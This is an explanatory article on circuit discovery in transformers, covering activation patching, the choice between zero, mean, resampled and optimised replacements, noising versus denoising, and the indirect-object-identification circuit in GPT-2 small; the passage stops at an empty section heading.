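# Circuit discovery and resample ablation in transformers

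## Transformers as graphs, and what it means for a component to matter

Circuit discovery is the search for the parts of a neural network that produce a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain an AI model's outputs by the computations inside it. In transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, researchers usually search by resample ablation. They replace the output of one part of the model with the output the same part gave on a different prompt, let the rest of the computation continue, and measure how much the prediction changes. A circuit is a small set of parts, and the connections between them, that researchers propose the model uses to produce the behaviour.

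### The residual stream

A language model takes in a prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for coming next. A transformer keeps one running vector for each position in the prompt. The vector starts as an embedding, a learned list of numbers that represents the token and its position. Each layer then updates the vector. First, several attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones. Each head compares a *query* vector from the current position with a *key* vector from each position so far, turns the matches into weights, and brings over a weighted mix of *value* vectors. Then an MLP layer, a small network with one hidden layer, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both heads and MLP layers add their results to the running vector instead of overwriting it.

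Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running vector the residual stream and built their analysis on the fact that it is a sum. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and each later term is whatever that layer added. The attention term splits further. Textbooks usually describe an attention layer as joining its heads' results end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same as giving each head its own matrix and adding up the products, so the heads of a layer work independently.

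A component (a head or an MLP layer, in most studies) therefore reads the sum of everything that earlier components have written. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with twelve layers of twelve heads, a head in the last layer reads a sum of 144 vectors: the embedding, 132 head outputs and 11 MLP outputs. Whatever the first layer wrote is still in that sum, unless a component in between wrote its negative. Multiplying the matrix with which an early component writes by the matrix with which a late one reads gives what Elhage and colleagues call "virtual weights", which measure how much of the early component's output the late one picks up, however many layers lie between them.

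This is why researchers can draw the model as a graph with an edge from each component to every later one, not just to the next layer. The running code keeps only the sum of the components' outputs and doesn't compute each edge separately. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a graph has to be faithful to the model's computation, but that more than one graph can meet this requirement. If each head gets separate edges into its query, key and value, the graph of GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. The graph also leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each component reads it. The scale depends on the whole sum, so the contributions are additive only up to that factor.

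### A task and two ways to score it

The standard worked example is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store ...", a model should continue with "John", the name that appears only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small does this. They generated prompts from 15 templates, a list of 100 first names, and short lists of places and objects. Every name, place and object was a single token, so prompts from the same template line up position by position.

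The main metric was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. A model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so a logit difference of $d$ means the right name is $e^d$ times as likely as the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56. Since $e^{3.56}\approx 35$, the model typically gives "John" about 35 times the probability of "Mary". A fall of 1 in the logit difference divides this ratio by about 2.7.

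The logit difference compares only the logits of the two names. The correct name had an average probability of only 49%, and nearly all the remaining probability went to words that were neither name. A component that raised both names' logits equally, perhaps because a name fits the sentence, would not change the logit difference.

KL divergence compares the whole output. If $P$ is the full model's distribution over next tokens and $Q$ the distribution after an intervention, then

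$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. It registers the component that raises both names. It also registers changes that have nothing to do with the task, and it has no sign, so an intervention that makes the model better at IOI counts as damage too. Conmy and colleagues chose KL divergence for their automated search. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference, partly because it can expose components that work against the right answer. Which is preferable depends on whether the analyst wants to explain the choice between two names or everything the model predicts at that point.

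### Activation patching

The basic experiment is activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, describes it as two prompts and three forward passes, a forward pass being one run of the model from input to output. On the IOI task it goes like this:

1. Take a clean prompt, such as the one above, and a corrupted prompt of the same length: "When Alice and Bob went to the store ...". No name repeats in the corrupted prompt, so it has no single right answer.
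2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save (cache) its activations.
3. Run it on the clean prompt and record the logit difference between "John" and "Mary".
4. Run it on the clean prompt again, but overwrite one component's output with the cached one. Everything later in the model computes as usual from the altered stream.
5. Compare the logit difference with the one from step 3.

Written out, with $M$ for the metric, $f$ for the model, $x$ and $x'$ for the clean and corrupted prompts and $c$ for the component, the score is

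$$s_c = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[c\,\leftarrow\,c(x')]})\big)$$

A large positive score means the component's output on the clean prompt was helping, while a negative score means it was hurting. Researchers usually average over many prompt pairs and repeat the experiment for every component. They can also copy activations from the clean run into the corrupted run, or insert zeros or an average instead of a cached activation, but the results may differ.

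The idea came from mediation analysis in statistics. In one of Judea Pearl's examples, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Mediation analysis measures how much of the drug's effect on the disease passes through the aspirin. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads as mediators, like the aspirin. Changing "The nurse said that" to "The man said that" raised the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" from about 0.14 to 13.1. To measure how much of this effect passed through particular neurons, they kept the original sentence but gave those neurons the values they would have had on the edited one. In a related experiment on pronouns, intervening on ten heads of GPT-2 small had as much effect as intervening on all 144.

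In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) used interchange interventions to test hypotheses about what an activation represents. For example, a researcher might suspect that one location in a network that adds three numbers holds the sum of the first two. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 1, 2, 3 but replaces that location's activation with the one from a run on 4, 5, 6. If the suspicion is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Geiger, Lu and colleagues objected that probing, an older method in which researchers train a classifier to read information off an activation, can find information the network never uses. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) popularized the approach under the name causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They added noise to the embedding of "The Space Needle" and restored clean activations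 one at a time to see which brought back the answer "Seattle". On average across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single layer-15 activation at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) treats all these terms, and resample ablation, as names for one technique.

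### Direct and total effect

Overwriting a component's output changes the input to every later component. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) notes that, in the graph, patching a node is the same as patching all the edges that leave it. The score from the experiment above therefore measures the component's total effect on the output, along all paths.

An invented example with three nodes shows why the route matters. Component B adds 3 to the logit difference at the output O. A later component, A, reads B and subtracts 2 whenever B is active, so the logit difference is 1. Suppose B's corrupted output is zero.

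- Patch B as a whole. A has nothing to react to, and the logit difference falls to 0. The total effect of B is 1.
- Patch only the edge from B to O. A still sees the clean B and still subtracts 2, so the result is −2. The direct effect of B is 3.
- Patch only the edge from B to A. A stays quiet and the result is 3. The effect of B by way of A is −2.

Someone who patched only whole components would rank B as a minor contributor, even though no other component pushes the output more strongly towards the right answer. The terms for these effects are easy to confuse. In the mediation literature, the "indirect effect" is the part of an input change's effect that passes through a given component. Activation patching measures this quantity, which corresponds to what circuit researchers call the component's total effect.

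Patching a single edge is easy in principle because the receiver's input is a sum. The simplest form of path patching subtracts the sender's clean output from the receiver's clean input and adds the sender's corrupted output (*Observable Propagation*, 2023). Every other component still receives the sender's clean output.

Wang and colleagues, who introduced the method, used a slightly looser version. After caching both runs, they ran the clean prompt with the sending head patched and all other heads frozen at their clean values, and recorded the receiver's resulting input. In a final clean run, they inserted that input at the receiver and recomputed everything after it. They did not freeze the MLP layers, so a "direct" connection between two heads in their paper includes any route through MLP layers.

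Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended this to any set of paths. Their example is a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a stream. Written in full, with a separate label for each appearance of the input, the network is

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3)+x_2\big)+f_0(x_1)+x_0$$

The graph has four copies of the input and four paths from input to output. To test whether $f_1$ uses the output of $f_0$, we can feed in the corrupted input at $x_3$ and the clean input everywhere else. If the model's output does not change, that path is unimportant on those inputs. Patching all of $f_0$ would not isolate this path, because $f_0$ also feeds the model's output directly.

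### The circuit for indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. They patched the direct path from each head to the output at the last token, "to", using replacement activations from prompts with three unrelated names. Only a few heads in the last layers had much effect. Patching three of them lowered the logit difference, and patching two others raised it. The researchers then looked for heads that fed the queries of the first three, found four, and repeated the search from those back to the early layers. They ended with 26 heads in seven groups. They number layers and heads from zero and write head 6 of layer 9 as 9.6.

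| Group | Heads | Role on the example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the token before was "Mary" |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "Mary", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "Mary", use the record left at "went" to signal the same repeat |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At "to", pick up the signal and turn the name movers away from "Mary" (S is the subject, the repeated name) |
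| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At "to", attend to "John" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | At "to", attend to names and push their logits down |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying if the name movers are ablated |

Patching located these heads, but the researchers had to examine attention patterns and weights to learn what the heads do. The name movers, for instance, put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name. When the researchers passed names through only those heads' weights, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

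In the graph behind this circuit, Wang and colleagues varied only the attention heads and left the MLP layers running. In early trials, GPT-2 small still did the task well after they knocked out any single MLP layer except the first, but it could not do the task at all once they knocked out every MLP layer after the first. So the 26 heads explain how attention routes the names when the MLP layers are working, but not what those layers contribute.

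### What "this component matters" asserts

To say that a head matters for IOI means that, on a specified set of prompts, replacing the head's output with a specified alternative changes a chosen metric of the task by a certain amount on average. That amount can change with the prompts, the replacement, the metric or the task, even if the model stays the same. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore ask that every such claim specify the graph, the measure of difference, the parts that supposedly matter, and the distribution from which the pairs of inputs are drawn. They count the dataset as part of the behaviour under study because a component can do different things on different kinds of text.

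The measured effect of the four S-inhibition heads depends heavily on which activations replace their own. Wang and colleagues patched all four heads at once, keeping the task and metric fixed. The logit difference was 3.55 without patching and fell to 2.45 with activations from prompts that had random names in the same pattern. When the replacement prompts instead swapped the two names in the opening clause ("When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave"), it fell to −0.99, so the model now preferred the wrong name. When they changed who did the giving ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave"), it fell to −3.16. The results differ because the heads carry two signals, one for which name repeats and a stronger one for where that name first appeared, and each replacement disturbs a different combination of them. An analyst who had tried only random names would have concluded that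 these heads play a modest role.

A component can matter even if patching it shows no effect. Patching can find only components whose output differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these will find components that handle the politician's identity. It will miss any that establish that the answer should be a country, because those do the same thing on both prompts, even though the model might well fail without them. An average effect near zero can also hide large effects on a few inputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest studying such inputs separately, because the model may handle them by a different mechanism.

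## What to put in the component's place

Wang and colleagues got very different results for the same four S-inhibition heads by changing only what they put in the heads' place. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so every ablation writes some vector into the residual stream. Researchers mostly choose from five replacements: zeros, the component's average output, its output on another prompt, its output on a noisy copy of the same prompt, or a constant trained to do as little damage as possible.

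### Zero and the mean

Zero ablation overwrites the component's output with zeros. Because components add their outputs to the stream, this deletes one term from the sum, and it tests whether the model can do the task with that term gone. Mean ablation overwrites the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains the difference by splitting a head's output on a prompt $x$ into two parts:

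$$c(x)=\mu+\delta(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the component's average output and $\delta(x)$ is the deviation from that average on prompt $x$. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. A head that writes the same vector on every prompt therefore scores zero under mean ablation, but it may score highly under zero ablation if later components depend on that vector.

How much zero ablation and mean ablation disagree depends on how far the mean activation $\mu$ is from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selected the top 1% of units for each of many grammatical phenomena and ablated them both ways. In most of the models tested, mean activations were very close to zero, and the accuracy drops from the two methods had a correlation of 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, where the means are often well away from zero, the correlation was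 only 0.541. The IOI circuit comes from the GPT-2 family, so the choice of method matters for some of the best-known work in the field.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the model, but uses zero ablation for its main experiments and repeats them with mean ablation as a check. *Thinking Sparks!* chose zero ablation because mean ablation could not distinguish the heads under study from a comparison group. Mean ablation of either group cut performance from about 60 to about 50. The paper treats its zero-ablation results only as evidence of what happens when the heads are completely absent. Zero has a clearer meaning in a model trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, because such a model has already had to work without some of them.

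A drawback of the mean is that it may not match anything the component ever outputs. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) averaged activations over 50 answers that a model had rated with high confidence and 50 with low confidence. They warn that the average doesn't encode medium confidence, much as averaging the embeddings of "brilliant" and "terrible" doesn't produce "mediocre".

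### Gaussian noise

In causal tracing, Meng and colleagues corrupted a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its subject. This method is attractive because it needs no second prompt.

Adding noise to an activation leaves the original signal underneath. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) objects that noise takes the model off its usual distribution, yet might have no effect where the activation is much larger than the noise. The results are also very sensitive to the noise level. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model could recover the right completion despite the corruption.

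In 2023, Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compared noise with token replacement, which swaps the key words for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". They first tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts, restoring the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, the kind of evidence Meng and colleagues had used to locate factual recall in the early and middle MLP layers. Token replacement gave a much weaker peak. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

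On IOI, Zhang and Nanda identified different heads with noise than with token replacement, whichever metric they used. With noise, two of the three metrics marked head 0.10, a duplicate token head, as harmful to the task, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. Noise also largely removed the head's normal attention from the second occurrence of the repeated name to the first. Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise broke early heads like this one by giving them inputs unlike any in training. They called this evidence tentative and did not claim that the sharper peak for factual recall was an illusion. On some arithmetic tasks, token replacement gave the sharper result. Despite their caution, they recommended token replacement, and in 2024 Heimersheim and Nanda reported that noise had seen little recent use.

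### The argument for resampling

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made the main case for resample ablation. Its argument starts from what people usually mean when they say a component doesn't matter, which is that its output carries no information relevant to the task. This is a weaker claim than saying that nothing in the model uses the output. Later layers may still need the output to have its usual size and spread, and replacing it with enormous numbers would wreck almost any real model.

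A test of the weaker claim should therefore keep the component's usual distribution of outputs and remove only their dependence on the current prompt. Redwood Research does this by drawing another prompt at random from the dataset and inserting the component's output on that prompt. Over many draws, each output appears as often as before, but is unrelated to the prompt the model is completing. If performance does not drop, the model did not need the component's information about that prompt.

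The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives three objections to the alternatives to resample ablation. First, replacing a component's output with zero or the mean takes the model off distribution in an unprincipled way. If the component's outputs lay on a ring, for example, the mean would fall in the empty middle.

The second is that the effect on performance is then unpredictable. Suppose a component is irrelevant on the data at hand, but fixing it at its mean happens to raise the model's estimates of some quantity. The component never outputs its mean in practice, so training could not correct this. If the model tends to guess too high, mean ablation makes its guesses worse and the component looks useful, but if the model tends to guess too low, mean ablation improves its guesses and the component looks harmful.

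The third objection is that a constant removes variation that the model may depend on. The appendix describes a hypothetical model with modules M1, M2 and M3, trained with dropout. The model normally uses M1 and M2, but when dropout zeroes M2, it uses M3 instead and does almost as well. Zero ablation triggers the same switch, so M2 appears to have been doing nothing. Resampling M2 instead gives the model wrong information in a normal-looking form, and performance drops. The appendix calls the example somewhat unrealistic. The objection is also weaker than the other two, because zero ablation correctly shows that the model can manage without M2 and is misleading only about whether the model normally uses it.

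An invented example makes the second objection concrete. A component writes a single number $a$ to the stream. The number is 2 if the prompt mentions a shop and 4 if it mentions a park, with half the prompts of each kind, and the setting has no bearing on the right answer. A later MLP layer computes the logit difference as

$$\text{LD}=2+|a-3|$$

which is 3 on every prompt. The three common ablations give three verdicts:

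| Replacement | Value of $a$ | Logit difference | Clean minus ablated | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5 | −2 | Hurts the task |
| Mean | 3 | 2 | 1 | Helps the task |
| Resample | 2 or 4 | 3 | 0 | Irrelevant |

Only resampling correctly shows whether the component carries useful information. Zero ablation accurately measures the effect of deleting the component, which would raise the logit difference to 5, but it does so in a modified model that receives an input the original never does.

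### The donor prompt sets the question

With resampling, the researcher must still choose the donor, the prompt that supplies the replacement. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". If the donor is the Italian version of the sentence, patching finds where the model represents the language. If the donor is "The Louvre is in", patching finds the parts that handle the landmark and recall its location. If the correct completion is the Colosseum's city for one prompt and its country for the other, patching finds what determines which fact about the landmark the model retrieves.

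They make a similar list for IOI. The table below applies it to the running example, "When John and Mary went to the store ...".

| Names in the donor prompt | Right answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary gave | John | Position of the right name |
| Mary and John … John gave | Mary | Identity of the right name, but not its position |
| John and Mary … John gave | Mary | Identity and position of the right name |
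| Alice and Bob … Bob gave | Alice | Which names appear, but not their pattern |
| John and Mary … Alice gave | None | Who gives, and so whether a name repeats |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie gave | None | Which names appear and whether one repeats |

The first donor swaps the two opening names and leaves the answer as "John". It works well for testing heads that track the position of the right name, but poorly for testing the name movers, which copy "John" to the output on both prompts. The second donor works well for the name movers and poorly for the position-tracking heads. The last donor has three distinct names, so it both changes the names and removes the repetition. It should therefore reveal all the heads involved in choosing between the names, but it can't show on its own whether a given head responds to the names or to the repetition.

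All of these donor prompts, even the one with three distinct names, keep the rest of the sentence the same, so none will reveal a component that establishes that a name should come next. A prompt drawn at random from ordinary text would reveal it, but would also turn up every component that helps with English grammar or with the topic of shopping. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between prompts for exploring what each component tracks, and a wide range of prompts for confirming a finished circuit.

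Matching the prompts closely also has a drawback. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson reserve the term "total ablation" for replacements that are statistically independent of the prompt, such as zero, the mean or a randomly drawn donor. A paired donor doesn't qualify because it shares most of its words with the original, and it may therefore reveal information that helps with the task.

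A donor activation comes from a different context, so it may disturb the model whatever it represents. Kumaran and colleagues controlled for this when testing whether Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, had already computed its confidence in an answer by the line break after the answer, before reaching the part of the prompt that asked for a rating. They replaced the residual stream at the line break with the one from another question. High-confidence and low-confidence recipients each received donors of both kinds, matched for the length of the question and answer. Swaps with donors at the recipient's own confidence level gave a baseline for the general disturbance. Donors with the opposite level shifted the rating towards their own, beyond that baseline. The same swaps at the next token had no such effect.

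### Where resampling misleads

A donor prompt with its own right answer removes information about the original answer and also adds evidence for its own. Suppose a component adds 2 to the logit of whichever name is right in its prompt, and the rest of the model adds 1 to the logit of the original right name. The clean logit difference is 3, and zeroing the component lowers it to 1. If the donor's answer is the other name, the component adds 2 to the wrong name's logit and the difference falls to −1. The measured effect is then 4, twice what the component contributes. If half the donors favour each name, the average difference is 1, the same as with zeroing, although every run gives either 3 or −1.

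Li and Janson call the loss of the original information *deletion* and the harm done by false information *spoofing*. In this example, spoofing accounts for half of the effect of 4. They distinguish two kinds of spoofing: the model may treat the prompt as if it were a different prompt, or it may receive contradictory information and behave in ways it never did in training.

The second kind undermines Redwood Research's first objection to zero and the mean. Resampling gives each component an output that is natural by itself but may not be natural in combination with the other outputs. In the IOI circuit, for example, the duplicate token heads and the induction heads both signal which name repeats. If a researcher patches only the induction heads, using a donor in which "John" repeats, the S-inhibition heads receive one signal for "Mary" and one for "John", a pair that no real prompt produces.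 Li and Janson argue that almost any intervention inside a network has this problem, because the activations are so closely related that most can be worked out from the others.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. The points $(r,0)$ and $(0,r)$ lie on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r,r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and outside the disc. The same thing eventually happens with any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes, where every combination of values is already natural.

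Leaving the natural range isn't always a problem. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, a displacement $v$ with $Wv=0$ has no effect. Grant and colleagues call such cases harmless. In the cases they call pernicious, the displacement activates a pathway that the model never uses on real prompts. That pathway may produce the answer the researcher expected, and so appear to confirm the hypothesis.

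The risk grows when researchers patch many components at once, as they do to isolate a circuit. In *Through the Looking Glass*, the choice of replacement made a difference of at most seven percentage points when researchers ablated the components they had identified as important. When they kept only those components and replaced everything else, the original prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampling. The paper doesn't treat this as evidence for using zeros, which also remove the components that were suppressing the answer.

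It also matters whether the patched components share a donor. If they do, their activations are at least consistent with each other. Giving each component a separate donor tests the stronger claim that even the relationships between these components are irrelevant. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* treats both as reasonable experiments but does not give every component its own donor, on the grounds that the model's internal inputs should keep some of their usual correlations, "though we're not sure exactly which ones matter".

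Kumaran and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, to measure how far their interventions moved an activation. At the line break in layer 25, 90% of pairs of natural activations had a similarity between 0.998 and 1.000. Mean ablation left a similarity of 0.999 to the original activation, which is within that range. The stronger of their two main steering interventions, which added a multiple of the direction separating high from low confidence, gave values of 0.992 and 0.994. Both are below the range, although the paper describes all its interventions as staying within natural variation.

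Their comparison with the next token is more persuasive. When they corrupted the answer, the activations at the line break and the next token moved by about the same amount. But restoring the clean activation at the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring it at the next token recovered none. General disturbance would not explain that difference. The cosine figures are weaker evidence, because two answers with opposite confidence ratings can also have a similarity of 0.998 or more, so the measure is barely sensitive to the signal the researchers were manipulating. They also give no cosine figures for the swaps between questions, the experiment closest to resample ablation.

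Distance from natural activations may be the wrong way to judge an intervention. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed later layers outside their natural range. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to find which successful interventions had depended on them, then checked whether distance from natural activations at the patched site would have identified those interventions. On a pronoun-gender task, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. The interventions that relied on a hidden pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the successful interventions that did not.

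Liu and Chen's results for unmodified models are more reassuring about ordinary patching. They restricted each later neuron to the range it has on natural prompts and measured how much of the decision disappeared. When they had patched in the whole residual stream at one position, no successful patch depended heavily on neurons outside their range. But this check can miss unnatural combinations of neuron values, which are the main worry with resampling. In the models with added pathways, it caught at least 80% of the cases in which individual neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

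### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson's alternative is to choose the replacement that does the least damage. They define the importance of a component by how well the model could do the task without it. Optimal ablation replaces the component's output with one constant for all prompts:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[L\big(f(x_{[c\,\leftarrow\,a]}),\,f(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $f$ is the model, $c$ the component and $L$ a measure of how far the ablated model's output is from the original, such as KL divergence. In practice they start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent.

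No total ablation can do less damage than the best constant. The damage from a random replacement is the average damage over the values it might take, and the best constant does no more damage than that average. Li and Janson therefore attribute any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation to spoofing. In the shop-and-park example, the best constant is either 2 or 4, and optimal ablation, like resampling, indicates that the component is irrelevant. In the example with the two names, the best constant is 0, and the effect is 2 instead of 4.

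On IOI, the extra damage was large. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 17.7% of the loss under resampling with random IOI prompts, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. Li and Janson also ranked the components by importance under each method and compared each ranking with the one from paired donors with three distinct names. Optimal ablation came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.907, against 0.828 for random resampling and 0.590 for zero ablation. If paired donors are the best of the older methods, as Li and Janson believe, this suggests that optimal ablation gives similar rankings without requiring matched prompts.

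Li and Janson acknowledge another possible explanation for a low loss, which is that a trained constant could activate mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task. They think a model is unlikely to have many such mechanisms, since they would waste capacity. The IOI circuit gives some reason to doubt this, because it includes eight backup heads that take over when the name movers are ablated. Redwood Research's third objection also applies to optimal ablation. In the example with M1, M2 and M3, zero is already a nearly harmless constant for M2, so optimal ablation would also make M2 look unimportant even though the model normally uses it.

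The best constant for one component depends on which others the researcher ablates with it. A search that removes connections one by one would therefore require retraining the constants for every candidate circuit, which Li and Janson consider intractable.

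## Patching in both directions

Wang and colleagues searched for the IOI circuit by putting corrupted activations into a clean run and measuring the change in logit difference. Researchers call this noising, and resample ablation is a form of it. Denoising does the opposite, putting clean activations into a corrupted run to see whether they restore the right answer. Meng and colleagues' causal tracing is a form of denoising. On some tasks, noising and denoising give almost unrelated rankings of a model's attention heads, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn against treating them as the same measurement.

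### What each experiment tests

The activation patching score $s_c$ from earlier is a noising score, so we can call it $N_c$. The matching denoising score starts from the corrupted prompt $x'$ and inserts the component's output on the clean prompt $x$:

$$D_c = M\big(f(x'_{[c\,\leftarrow\,c(x)]})\big)-M\big(f(x')\big)$$

A large $N_c$ means that $c$ is needed when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt, because the other components can't make up for its loss. A large $D_c$ means that the clean output of $c$ is enough to restore the behaviour in an otherwise corrupted run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives the usual shorthand that noising finds necessary components and denoising finds sufficient ones. This shorthand leaves out whether the rest of the model is clean or corrupted, and the results depend heavily on that.

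### AND, OR and addition

Suppose components A and B feed a later component C, and only C feeds the output. A and B both equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The table shows the output when C combines them by AND, by OR or by addition.

| Run | A | B | A AND B | A OR B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Clean, with A noised | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
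| Corrupted, with A denoised | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Effect of noising A** | | | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Effect of denoising A** | | | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two patched runs give the same output, but noising compares it with the clean run's output and denoising compares it with the corrupted run's. Under AND, a run with one clean input gives the same output as the corrupted run, so noising shows the full effect and denoising shows none. Under OR, it gives the same output as the clean run, so the results are reversed. Under addition, its output is halfway between the clean and corrupted outputs, so each experiment shows an effect of 1, half the total.

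The same holds for B. Patching C gives the full effect in both directions, so a researcher who only denoised the AND circuit would find C and miss both of its inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda use the AND and OR cases to explain the difference. They suggest that AND structures arise in transformers when a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures when heads back each other up.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) showed that the gap between the two scores is what statisticians call an interaction:

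$$N_c-D_c = M_{11}-M_{10}-M_{01}+M_{00}$$

The first subscript is 1 if the component's output is clean and 0 if it is corrupted, and the second is set the same way for the input to the rest of the model. In the table, the interaction is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for addition. The interaction tends to shrink as the two prompts become more alike, and it is 0 if the later layers respond linearly to the change.

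To see how much this matters, they noised and denoised every attention head and compared the two rankings. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.996 on subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ by one word. On IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but only 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three unrelated names was 0.15.

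Noising and denoising each missed heads that Wang and colleagues had placed in the IOI circuit. With three unrelated names, the name mover 9.9 had the highest denoising score of any head in GPT-2 small, 2.575, but its noising score of 0.294 ranked twelfth. All nine previous token, duplicate token and induction heads ranked in the top 26 under noising, but only head 5.5 did under denoising. These heads signal that a name repeats. Restoring that signal in a prompt about Alice, Bob and Charlie has little effect on the choice between "John" and "Mary", because the prompt contains neither name for the name movers to copy.

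The search can miss components even when the two directions closely agree. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, the rankings nearly matched, but noising left all four induction heads out of its top 26. One of them, head 5.5, had ranked second under noising when the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names. The interaction also doesn't reliably identify the gate. The negative name movers have positive interactions, as inputs to an AND gate would, yet they lower the logit of the correct name.

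### Restoring a component and corrupting everything else

When a researcher denoises a head by restoring its clean activation in a corrupted run, the model recomputes every later component from a residual stream that now contains the clean signal. Those later components can carry the signal to the output, so denoising does not test whether the head could do the task alone.

Suppose A feeds B, B feeds the output, and each copies its input. All values are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If we restore A's clean value in the corrupted run (denoising), B recomputes to 1 and the output becomes 1. If we instead keep A clean and corrupt everything else, B is held at 0 and the output is 0. Denoising therefore shows that A is enough to restore the output provided B can respond to it, while corrupting everything else shows that a complete circuit must also include B.

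*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists the direction of an ablation and the set of components ablated as separate choices. Noising can test whether a single component is necessary or, when applied to everything outside a circuit, whether the circuit is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the latter test to confirm a finished circuit.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, part of a series on choosing between rival circuits, patches the circuit and its complement in each direction, which gives four scores. Restoring the circuit in a corrupted run and corrupting the complement in a clean run both combine a clean circuit with a corrupted complement. The two experiments would be identical if the researcher fixed every activation, but the unpatched part can still respond to the patch. In the toy network, patching the circuit itself, in either direction, gave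 several candidates perfect scores. Patching the complement narrowed the candidates to one set of nodes, though circuits with those nodes but different edges remained tied.

### Logic gates in circuit search

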